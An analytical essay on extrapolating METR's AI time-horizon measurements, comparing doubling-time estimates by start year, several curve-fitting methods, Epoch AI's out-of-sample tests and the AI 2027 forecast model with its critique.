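ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the listed times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy ones, k is below 1, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. The last row of the table shows the result if the people who timed the hard tasks worked 1.65 times as fast as those who timed the easy ones. A gap of that size is plausible, given how much individual times vary.

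The bias could also run the other way. METR says that the contractors who timed software tasks had more experience than those who timed machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench's eight-hour problems are all in machine learning. If less experienced people worked more slowly on those, the listed times for the long tasks would be too high, and growth would be slower than it appears. Settling the question would require comparing the same people's speed on easy and hard tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to do so.

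## One dataset, three start years and a missed 2026 forecast

METR's TH1.1 scores give a doubling time of 196 days for a line that starts in 2019, 131 days for one that starts in 2023, and 89 days for one that starts in 2024. All three lines end with the same recent models, so the doubling times differ because of which older models the forecaster leaves out. The table lists the published figures and the yearly growth each implies.

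| Line starts in | Published | Scores used | Doubling time (days) | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | March 2025 | TH1 | 212 | 171 to 249 | 3.3× |
| 2019 | January 2026 | TH1 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6× |
| 2019 | January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 for the three oldest models | 196 | not given | 3.6× |
| 2023 | January 2026 | TH1 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6× |
| 2023 | January 2026 | TH1.1 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 6.9× |
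| 2023 | February 2026 | TH1.1, with newer models | about 123 | not given | 7.8× |
| 2024 | January 2026 | TH1 | 109 | not given | 10× |
| 2024 | January 2026 | TH1.1 | 89 | not given | 17× |

The 123-day figure quoted in Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI* dates from February, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6. On the TH1.1 scores, moving the start from 2019 to 2023 shortens the doubling time by 65 days. Rescoring the models shortened the doubling time measured from 2023 by 34 days, about half as much.

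People often drop the start year when they repeat these numbers. Yrimon wrote in *Yrimon's Shortform* that the doubling time on METR's graph went from 212 or 213 days to 128 after two new models came out. But 212 days is the doubling time since 2019, and 128 is close to METR's doubling time since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, although METR's original headline figure was seven months.

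### Three projections from Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a TH1.1 horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The end of 2026 was 402 days away, enough time for 3.27 doublings at 123 days each, which would multiply the horizon by 9.6.

| Doubling time | Start of the line | Doublings by the end of 2026 | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019 | 1.9 | 20 hours |
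| 123 days | 2023 | 3.3 | 51 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 | 4.5 | 122 hours |

The choice of start year changes the forecast sixfold over thirteen months. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was also uncertain, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, but that factor of 4.3 stays the same however far ahead the forecast goes. The gap between the fastest and slowest lines exceeds it after about 320 days, in October 2026. For a forecast of a few months, the uncertainty in Opus 4.5's horizon mattered more than the choice of start year.

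Some people thought Opus 4.5's score was too high. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* took the rate of improvement between two smaller Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and applied it to Claude Opus 4. On the TH1 scores, this predicts a horizon of a little under three hours for Opus 4.5, against the 4.8 hours that METR first reported. On other benchmarks, Opus 4.5 was much closer to its predicted result. If it was only as far ahead as its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) implied, its horizon should have been about 200 minutes, which would lower the 51-hour projection to 32 hours. The Sonnet comparison has its own anchoring problem, though, because it starts at Opus 4 and takes its slope from two other models.

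Starting from the latest model was still a large improvement on extending the original line. When Opus 4.5 came out, its horizon was already about three times the value on METR's 212-day line. Extending that line to the end of 2026 would have given a forecast of only 6 hours.

### Cotra's January forecast

Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast had assumed slow progress in algorithms, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, two weeks before METR published TH1.1, she forecast what the longest 50 per cent horizon would be at the end of the year.

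Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, started from the trend since 2019, in which time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year. Another year at that rate would take Opus 4.5's horizon from five hours to somewhat less than 20. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

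Starting from the old score of 289 minutes, Cotra's median implies a doubling every 174 days, and the 80th percentile implies one every 132 days. The median was therefore close to the 165-day doubling time since 2023 on the TH1 scores. Two weeks later METR revised that doubling time to 131 days, so the forecast had given only about a one-in-five chance to growth faster than the new estimate.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours, and then corrected this to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. From there, the horizon had to double only once more in almost eleven months to reach the median forecast. In March Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure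 it.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She also pointed to agents that had written a C compiler and a web browser, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, but they made it hard to believe that a model would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

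### How much one noisy point could show

The point estimates for the two Opus models are 1.2 doublings apart, or one doubling every two months. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 equals the score of Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress, while the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this range implies, because both models took the same tasks and share some errors. But ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for horizons by a further 14 per cent.

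The score also did little to distinguish between the three start years. The projections from Opus 4.5 ranged from 7 to 9.5 hours for February, all well inside the interval. Alexander Barry's adjustment for noise in the task times lowered Opus 4.6's score to 7 hours 38 minutes, between the two slowest projections. Reaching 24 hours in December from that level requires a doubling about every 200 days, almost exactly the long-run rate. If the adjusted score was right, Cotra's January median was still on track.

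Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 essay about the faster trend, found another reason for doubt. At the 80 per cent level, Opus 4.6 was roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One commenter took this as a sign that noise had raised the 50 per cent figure, and another reported that some METR staff thought the same. A success curve that is too shallow would raise that figure.

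The score was weak evidence about the growth rate, and Cotra was right to put more weight on the individual tasks. Later measurements on TH1.1 could not settle what the growth rate was. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By May, METR was calling any reading above 16 hours unreliable, so even Cotra's original median was too high for the suite to measure reliably.

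### The case for starting late

The main argument for dropping the oldest models is that developers built them differently. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned mostly by predicting text. Newer models also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If RL now determines how fast models improve, the growth from 2019 to 2023 came from a process that no longer matters much, and adding data from that period makes the forecast worse.

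*METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and notes that the ECI also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's, and attributes it to reasoning models.

Gregory Lewis objects to this kind of evidence in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*. He argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Claiming that progress has accelerated requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Two measures can both show acceleration without confirming each other if they stretch the same part of the scale.

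METR's scale may do this where the later lines start, in the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified. That stretch contains about 30 per cent of the doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, compared with 48 per cent for a line starting at the March 2023 GPT-4 and 43 per cent for one starting at GPT-4o. Some of the extra speed in the later lines could therefore come from the tasks, but it is hard to say how much because METR's horizons closely match Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates.

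A more specific weakness of the line from 2024 is that it leaves out a slow year and keeps the fast growth that followed. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that horizons hardly grew between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, rising from 5 minutes to 9. On the new tasks the rise is smaller, from 3.5 minutes to about 5, or half a doubling in fourteen months. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, horizons then doubled six times in 560 days, or once every 93 days, which is close to METR's 89-day figure. A line from the first GPT-4 includes both periods and gives a doubling time of 151 days.

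Starting in 2024 could still be reasonable, since the way models are built may have changed between the slow year and the fast growth. But a forecaster who picks the start after seeing the graph will tend to pick a low point, which makes the line steeper.

### The case for a long record

Each model has more influence on the trend when the record is short. In January, METR had TH1.1 scores for 11 frontier models, compared with 17 under TH1, and only some of them dated from 2024 or later. METR also warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. One missing model hardly affects a doubling time fitted from 2019, but it could change one fitted from 2024 by several days.

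A short record may also capture a temporary burst of growth. Ryan Greenblatt raised this possibility in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, where he estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought that RL might bring horizons of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was just over two. The data seemed consistent with a single jump at o3, in April 2025, followed by growth near the old rate. He expected a doubling about every 170 days over the next two years. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon, that rate would give only 27 hours by the end of 2026.

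The evidence for a return to the old rate disappeared after the rescoring. Growth from o3 to GPT-5 was equivalent to a doubling every 204 days on the TH1 scores but every 137 days on TH1.1, because GPT-5's score rose more than o3's. Two models less than four months apart could not support a conclusion about the trend in either direction.

*METR Time Horizons* considers the fast growth real but agrees that it is probably temporary. Developers could increase RL quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it makes up a large part, further increases require larger budgets, so the essay expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and return to doubling every seven months.

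Such a burst would still permanently raise the level. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven adds 3.4 doublings, making every later horizon about ten times longer than it would have been. After the burst, the sensible forecast starts from the latest level and applies the long-run slope. Cotra did almost exactly that in January, so her method would have worked if the burst had ended with Opus 4.5.

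There are signs that the fast pace continued. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic in which she took no part. It found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, on an internal version of the ECI. The investigators attributed most of the continuing speed to AI automating research, which would not run out for the same reason as the early growth of RL. The finding concerns one company, and METR's public report leaves out most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

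Neither a long nor a short record would help much if the growth rate keeps changing. Cotra suggested in March that very long tasks might be easier than they look, because people usually split a months-long project into parts that take a few weeks. An agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might then keep making progress on much larger projects. She doubted this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. A commenter on Greenblatt's post noted that RL could slow growth because it needs finished attempts to learn from, and a model's attempt at an eight-month task could take longer than a two-month doubling time allows.

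### METR's November 2026 update

METR replaced TH1.1 with the TH2 suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), or tenfold growth a year. This estimate falls between the TH1.1 doubling times for trend lines starting in 2023 and 2024.

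At this rate, starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours gives 68 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours gives 96 hours, and starting from Barry's adjusted figure gives 61. All three are well above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours, and the highest is close to her March guess. The January forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4, provided that TH1.1 and TH2 would give the same model roughly the same horizon.

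Any line from TH1.1 scores to TH2 scores depends on that condition too, and a mismatch between the two again distorts a short record more than a long one. Suppose the true doubling time is 110 days, and TH2 horizons are either twice or half as long as TH1.1 horizons for the same model. A line from the first GPT-4 to November 2026 covers about 12 doublings, so the mismatch changes the two-point doubling time to 102 or 120 days. A line from the start of 2025 covers only about six, so the result is 95 or 131 days.

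Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Relying on estimated lengths was already a weakness of TH1.1. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, the newest models' horizons will be too long and the trend line too steep.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so the fast doubling may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

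## Epoch AI's test of eight ways to fit all the points

In the January 2026 update, METR listed old and new scores for seven models, from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. An ordinary least-squares line through the seven TH1.1 scores gives a doubling time of 138 days, but leaving out the March 2023 GPT-4 lowers it to 113 days. Because removing one score changes the result by 25 days, it makes sense to look for a steadier method.

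The seven scores are better for comparing methods than for estimating the trend, because METR rescored 14 models and none of these seven came out between November 2023 and February 2025. Adding GPT-4o's score of 5 minutes, from another METR table, brings the least-squares estimate to 131 days, which happens to match METR's own figure from its fuller set.

### The median of all the slopes

The Theil–Sen method calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median:

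slope = median of (zⱼ − zᵢ)/(tⱼ − tᵢ) over all pairs of points

The seven points form 21 pairs, and each pair gives a slope for the base-2 logarithm of the score against release date. The slopes range from a decline between o3 and Claude Opus 4, which came out a month later and scored lower, to a doubling every 50 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. The median slope gives a doubling time of 117 days. Without the first GPT-4, 15 pairs remain and the median slope gives 116 days.

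A bad score distorts only the pairs that include it. The first GPT-4 is in six of the 21 pairs, and doubling or halving its score does not change the median. The same changes move the least-squares estimate to 155 and 124 days, respectively.

The method also works when several readings are wrong. In the invented series of twenty readings, where the first five were twice too high, least squares gave a doubling time of 6.7 months instead of 6. Theil–Sen gives exactly 6, because 115 of the 190 pairs contain either two correct readings or two with the same error, and so give the correct slope. If a share ε of the readings have unrelated errors, about (1 − ε)² of the pairs contain two correct readings. When more than 29 per cent of the readings are wrong, fewer than half the pairs do, and the median can be far from the true value.

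With seven points, though, the median is less stable than it looks. None of the 21 slopes implies a doubling time between 117 and 137 days, so a small change in the list can move the median across that gap. A forecaster could reasonably leave out Claude Opus 4, which was never at the frontier on these scores.

| Method | All seven models | Without the first GPT-4 | Without Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
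| Ordinary least squares | 138 days | 113 days | 137 days |
| Theil–Sen | 117 days | 116 days | 137 days |
| Least squares weighted by precision | 139 days | 113 days | 137 days |

The Theil–Sen estimate barely changes when the oldest model is removed, but it moves by 20 days when an unremarkable one is removed. The first GPT-4 also has little effect on it. That is appropriate if GPT-4's score is a measurement error, but if GPT-4 really was ahead of its time and progress then stalled for months, using the median discards real information about progress.

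### Weighting the points by their precision

Weighted least squares gives precise scores more influence. It chooses the level a and slope b that minimise

Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − a − btᵢ)², with wᵢ = 1/σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the uncertainty in score i. Twice the uncertainty means a quarter of the weight.

The weights in the table come from the widths of METR's confidence intervals, measured in doublings. They hardly change the result because the intervals have similar widths. For all seven models, the upper end is between 2.7 and 4.7 times the lower end. Weighting matters more for newer models for which the tasks have become too easy. Cotra quotes an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which gives that model about a sixth of o3's weight. Adding it at 12 hours shortens the ordinary estimate from 138 days to 133, but the weighted estimate only from 139 to 137.

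The two GPT-4 scores probably deserve less weight than their intervals imply. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at the same task all ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent, so repeated attempts add less information than independent ones would. Their own horizon estimates for some models in the 2-to-15-minute range also fell outside METR's intervals.

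The weights should also account for real differences between models. If models scatter around the trend with variance τ² even when the measurements are perfect, the right weight is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and a large τ makes the weights nearly equal. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian model for the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

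### Four measures and four lists of models

All three methods assume the points follow one straight line. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested that assumption on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2 (a test of writing machine-learning code).

The mathematics index shows how the researchers put different questions on one scale. They modelled a system's chance of answering question j correctly as

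p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's success curve, θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. They then stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Fixing a scale at two models sounds like an anchoring problem, but here it is harmless. It multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it can't create or hide an acceleration.

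The GPT-3.5 score calls for more caution. Epoch AI took it from one of its earlier analyses to extend the ECI series back to March 2022, and an isolated early point has high leverage on the fitted trend. If the score is too low, early progress looks too fast, which hides a later acceleration, and if the score is too high, early progress looks too slow, which exaggerates the acceleration.

Epoch AI also varied which releases counted. One list contained only models that beat every earlier model when they came out, as METR's trend lines do. Another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two versions turned the record-setters into a daily series, either holding the best score flat until the next record or drawing a straight line between records. Interpolating keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster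 progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

### The eight curves

In the table, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation. METR's horizons enter as logarithms.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for METR's horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | One doubling time throughout |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and non-reasoning models | Two doubling times, with a possible jump |
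| Piecewise linear | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | The doubling time may change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | The doubling time shortens very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Growth speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Growth speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The logarithm itself grows exponentially |
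| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The horizon becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI used a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to decide whether to include the change of slope in the piecewise curve. It restricted the curved formulas so that they could only speed up. The piecewise or split fits could show a slowdown, but the test included no S-curve.

### Fitting the past and predicting the next six months

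A flexible curve has an unfair advantage if the only test is how well it fits known data. A quadratic with c set to zero is a straight line, so the best quadratic can never fit worse than the best line. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve on data that it had not yet seen, in what statisticians call expanding-window cross-validation:

1. Take only the observations up to an early cutoff, such as January 2024 for METR's horizons or June 2024 for the ECI.
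2. Fit all eight curves to them by ordinary least squares.
3. Predict the scores over the next six months and calculate the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss.
4. Add the next observation, refit the curves and predict again, until the data run out.

The curve with the lowest average error wins. Epoch AI also calculated errors for the next observation alone and for horizons of 3, 9 and 12 months, but it chose in advance to judge the curves on the six-month horizon. This prevented the researchers from choosing a horizon afterwards to favour a particular curve.

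Two rounds of the next-observation version, using METR's seven scores and then Opus 4.6, show why the test is useful.

| Model to predict | Data used | Straight line | Quadratic | METR's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Six models, up to GPT-5 | 4.8 hours | 13.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Seven models, up to Opus 4.5 | 7.1 hours | 13.2 hours | 12 hours |

The quadratic fits the first six scores much better, with about a quarter of the line's squared error, because it can bend around the two nearly equal GPT-4 scores. But its forecast for Opus 4.5 is too high by a factor of 2.5, while the line's is only about 10 per cent too low. In the next round the quadratic is much closer than the line. The line's average error is smaller, at 0.45 doublings against 0.73, but two forecasts are weak evidence for choosing a curve.

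Epoch AI's series were longer, but still short enough that a single AI model could determine which curve won. The researchers therefore dropped each observation in turn and checked whether the winner changed. For the daily series, they dropped each continuous block covering 10 per cent of the data. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials joined a set of "best-performing" curves. This threshold is lenient for a series of 20 releases or fewer, because a curve can qualify by beating the original winner in just one trial. Epoch AI describes the check as approximate, not as a formal significance test.

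### Separate lines for reasoning models

The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all sped up relative to a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. The best description across the three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was roughly two to three times as steep. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would double every 2.3 to 3.5 months on the steeper line.

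WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Its conditions are unusual. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of work. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The three accelerating measures are less independent than they look because they all lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the split, so the study is much stronger evidence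 for a speed-up than for any particular new growth rate.

The split appeals to forecasters worried about anchors because GPT-4 falls on the older line and so no longer affects the slope that the forecast uses. GPT-4 still affects the size of the apparent acceleration, because a score that is too high makes the older line too shallow, which makes the newer one look steeper by comparison.

### A jump can look like a steeper slope

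Fitting separate lines also avoids an error that a single line makes when the level shifts. Suppose a quantity doubles every 6 months for two years, with a sudden extra doubling halfway through. For many evenly spaced points, a midpoint jump of J doublings in a record of length T adds about 1.5J/T to the least-squares slope. The fitted doubling time here is 4.4 months, although the quantity doubled every 6 months both before and after the jump. Fitting one line to each half recovers the 6-month doubling time and the jump, but each line has half as many points.

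The distinction matters for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, a family of larger Anthropic models. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the faster line started ten weeks later to give the new model time to affect research. A jump alone does not explain the data, but leaving it out could make the change of pace look larger than it was. dprkay still thinks METR's doubling may be right for the most recent months.

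Which company's models are at the frontier can also affect where a break appears. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the ECI's 2024 break came mainly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and took over the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025 and caught up. On this reading, the later break might be the same shift to reasoning models, reaching Anthropic later. That would weaken the case that AI automating research caused it. METR's main evidence on the cause is confidential, so outsiders can't settle the question from the curve.

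### Four curves that agree about the past

Moss reached a less confident conclusion than Epoch AI from METR's TH1.1 results. The reanalysis estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, and tried four curves for the growth in ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1. All four fit the existing results about equally well.

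The table gives Moss's average forecast dates for reaching two 50 per cent horizons. The longer horizon is a threshold in a well-known AI forecast.

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

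The straight line and the quadratic reach the one-month horizon 10 months apart and the 125-year horizon 31 months apart. The S-curve almost never reaches either horizon. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the value assumed at the start. The power law allows growth to speed up or slow down, and its fit favoured speeding up.

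Moss and Epoch AI disagree less than their headlines suggest. Moss compared curves by how well they predicted individual results left out of the fit, while the neighbouring results stayed in. That mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps in the past. Epoch AI tested how well curves predicted later scores, which is harder and closer to a forecaster's job. Moss also did not fit a line with a break, the shape that did best in Epoch AI's test. Moss would have tried a break around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the TH1.1 data did not go back far enough. A later version added METR's older scores, which produced a visible kink that the smooth curves fit poorly.

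Moss admits that even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. Separately, the choice of success rate makes the level of the horizon uncertain. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and Moss estimated that requiring 80 per cent success on a random task, instead of on one of average difficulty for its length, shortens the horizon by roughly a factor of ten. The straight-line fit then reaches a one-month horizon in October 2030 instead of February 2029. Researchers who work with METR replied that its method is already closer to the random-task definition, and one of them had obtained 80 per cent horizons twice as long as METR's with a similar model. The dispute is almost entirely about the level, so it affects forecasts of distant dates much less than the choice of curve does.

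### The plateau that did not arrive

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published an S-curve that typically missed METR's horizons by 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because their curve had an extra parameter and, unlike METR's, was fitted to minimise errors in minutes. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, so the smaller error doesn't show that their curve forecasts better.

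An S-curve is especially hard to pin down before it bends. Its formula is

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth is steepest and r is the early growth rate. Well before t₀ this is almost exactly Ke^(r(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential. Doubling K and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves that early part unchanged. Data from the early part therefore cannot distinguish a ceiling of 4 hours from one of 8, or of 8,000. METR gives the same reason for not using such curves: small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

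Later models soon passed the four-hour ceiling that Ge and colleagues' curve implied. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly ten times the ceiling, too large a gap for METR's change of task suite to explain. The ECI shows no plateau either. Its scale is set so that GPT-5 scores 150, and Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

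The paper's more interesting idea was that several S-curves can combine into something that looks exponential. Ge and colleagues modelled the horizon as the base model's ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They put the steepest growth in the base model's ability at November 2024 and in the reasoning boost at June 2026. They proved that a product of such curves grows exponentially at first, keeps rising as one technology takes over from another, and flattens after the last curve passes its steepest point. This version stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

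Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid exponential growth that November, so this version of the forecast failed too. The idea behind it is harder to refute, because a new technology can always start another S-curve. Ge and colleagues said their plateau assumed no further breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. But a theory that cannot predict when the next breakthrough will come gives a forecaster little reason to prefer its plateau to a straight line.

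### What more points cannot repair

Using many points solves much of the problem of a single bad anchor. Least squares reduces the effect of one misread score, Theil–Sen can limit the effect of several, and testing predictions on unseen data shows when a curve has been fitted to noise. None of these methods can correct a fault in the scale that all the scores share, even if a forecaster adds more models.

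The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI, is a fault of this kind. More models from the GPT-4 era would make the estimate of the trend through that stretch more precise but would not correct the scale. Out-of-sample testing doesn't help either, because the held-out scores use the same scale, so a curve can score best by predicting the distortion.

The same thing could happen at the top of the range. Nguyen and Fithian point out that tasks longer than METR's 30-hour maximum may not keep getting harder for AI at the same steady rate. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 40-hour and 400-hour tasks, a modest improvement in ability will move horizons through that whole range, and all of Epoch AI's accelerating curves will seem better supported. If difficulty instead rises steeply there, steady progress will look like a plateau.

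## AI Futures Project forecasts that start from one recent measurement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, projected forward from one recent METR score, whereas Epoch AI and Moss fitted curves to many scores. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with forecasts meant to show that the date was plausible.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods, time-horizon extension, calculates how long METR's time horizons would take to reach the length such a system would need.

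### A 15-minute start and a shrinking doubling time

The forecast started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Its central estimate for the current doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 months. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years of human work, while the other put it at 1.5 months. They added time for the system to become fast and cheap enough, then shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up research in the meantime.

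The forecasters gave a constant doubling time a probability of only 40 to 45 per cent. They gave about the same probability to faster-than-exponential growth, and the remainder to slower growth. For the faster case, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* assumes that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1 and the third about 3.6.

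If T₀ is the first doubling time and r is 0.9, the time needed for n doublings is

T₀(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T₀(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As n increases, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T₀/(1 − r), which here is 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, and the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Before then, the horizon after t months is

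H(t) = H₀(1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and −6.58 is ln 2 divided by ln 0.9.

At first this curve is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. After one year it gives a horizon of 1.9 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for a constant 4.5-month doubling time. After three years it gives about five years of human work, compared with 64 hours.

Shrinking doubling times also make the choice of threshold much less important. With a constant doubling time, the horizon takes 45 months to reach 1.5 months and 73 months to reach 10 years. With shrinking doubling times, it takes 29 and 37 months, so two forecasters whose thresholds differ by a factor of 80 would get dates only eight months apart.

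### Changing the start by a factor of a million

The starting horizon matters just as little. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, pointed out that it does not appear in the 45-month limit. titotal also describes a test in which a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

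Lifland initially replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were very different. But the full simulation also included runs with a constant doubling time, whose forecasts depend on the starting horizon. When critics looked only at the runs with shrinking doubling times, changing the starting horizon from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours, a factor of about a million, barely moved the forecast date.

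The table shows why. It gives the number of months needed to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold, without the adjustments for cost and faster research.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% shorter, curve shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 milliseconds | 145 | 43 | 231 |
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 | 37 |
| 4 hours | 55 | 33 | 21 |

Lifland then agreed that this behaviour was probably wrong. He would have considered such rapid acceleration much less likely from a lower starting horizon, so the team had in effect tied the rate at which doubling times shrink to the present horizon. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* recommends the correction in the last column. The correction makes the doubling time depend on the horizon, not the date, so a weaker AI must start with a longer doubling time. The doubling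 time is 24 months at a horizon of 15 milliseconds and 4.5 months at 15 minutes.

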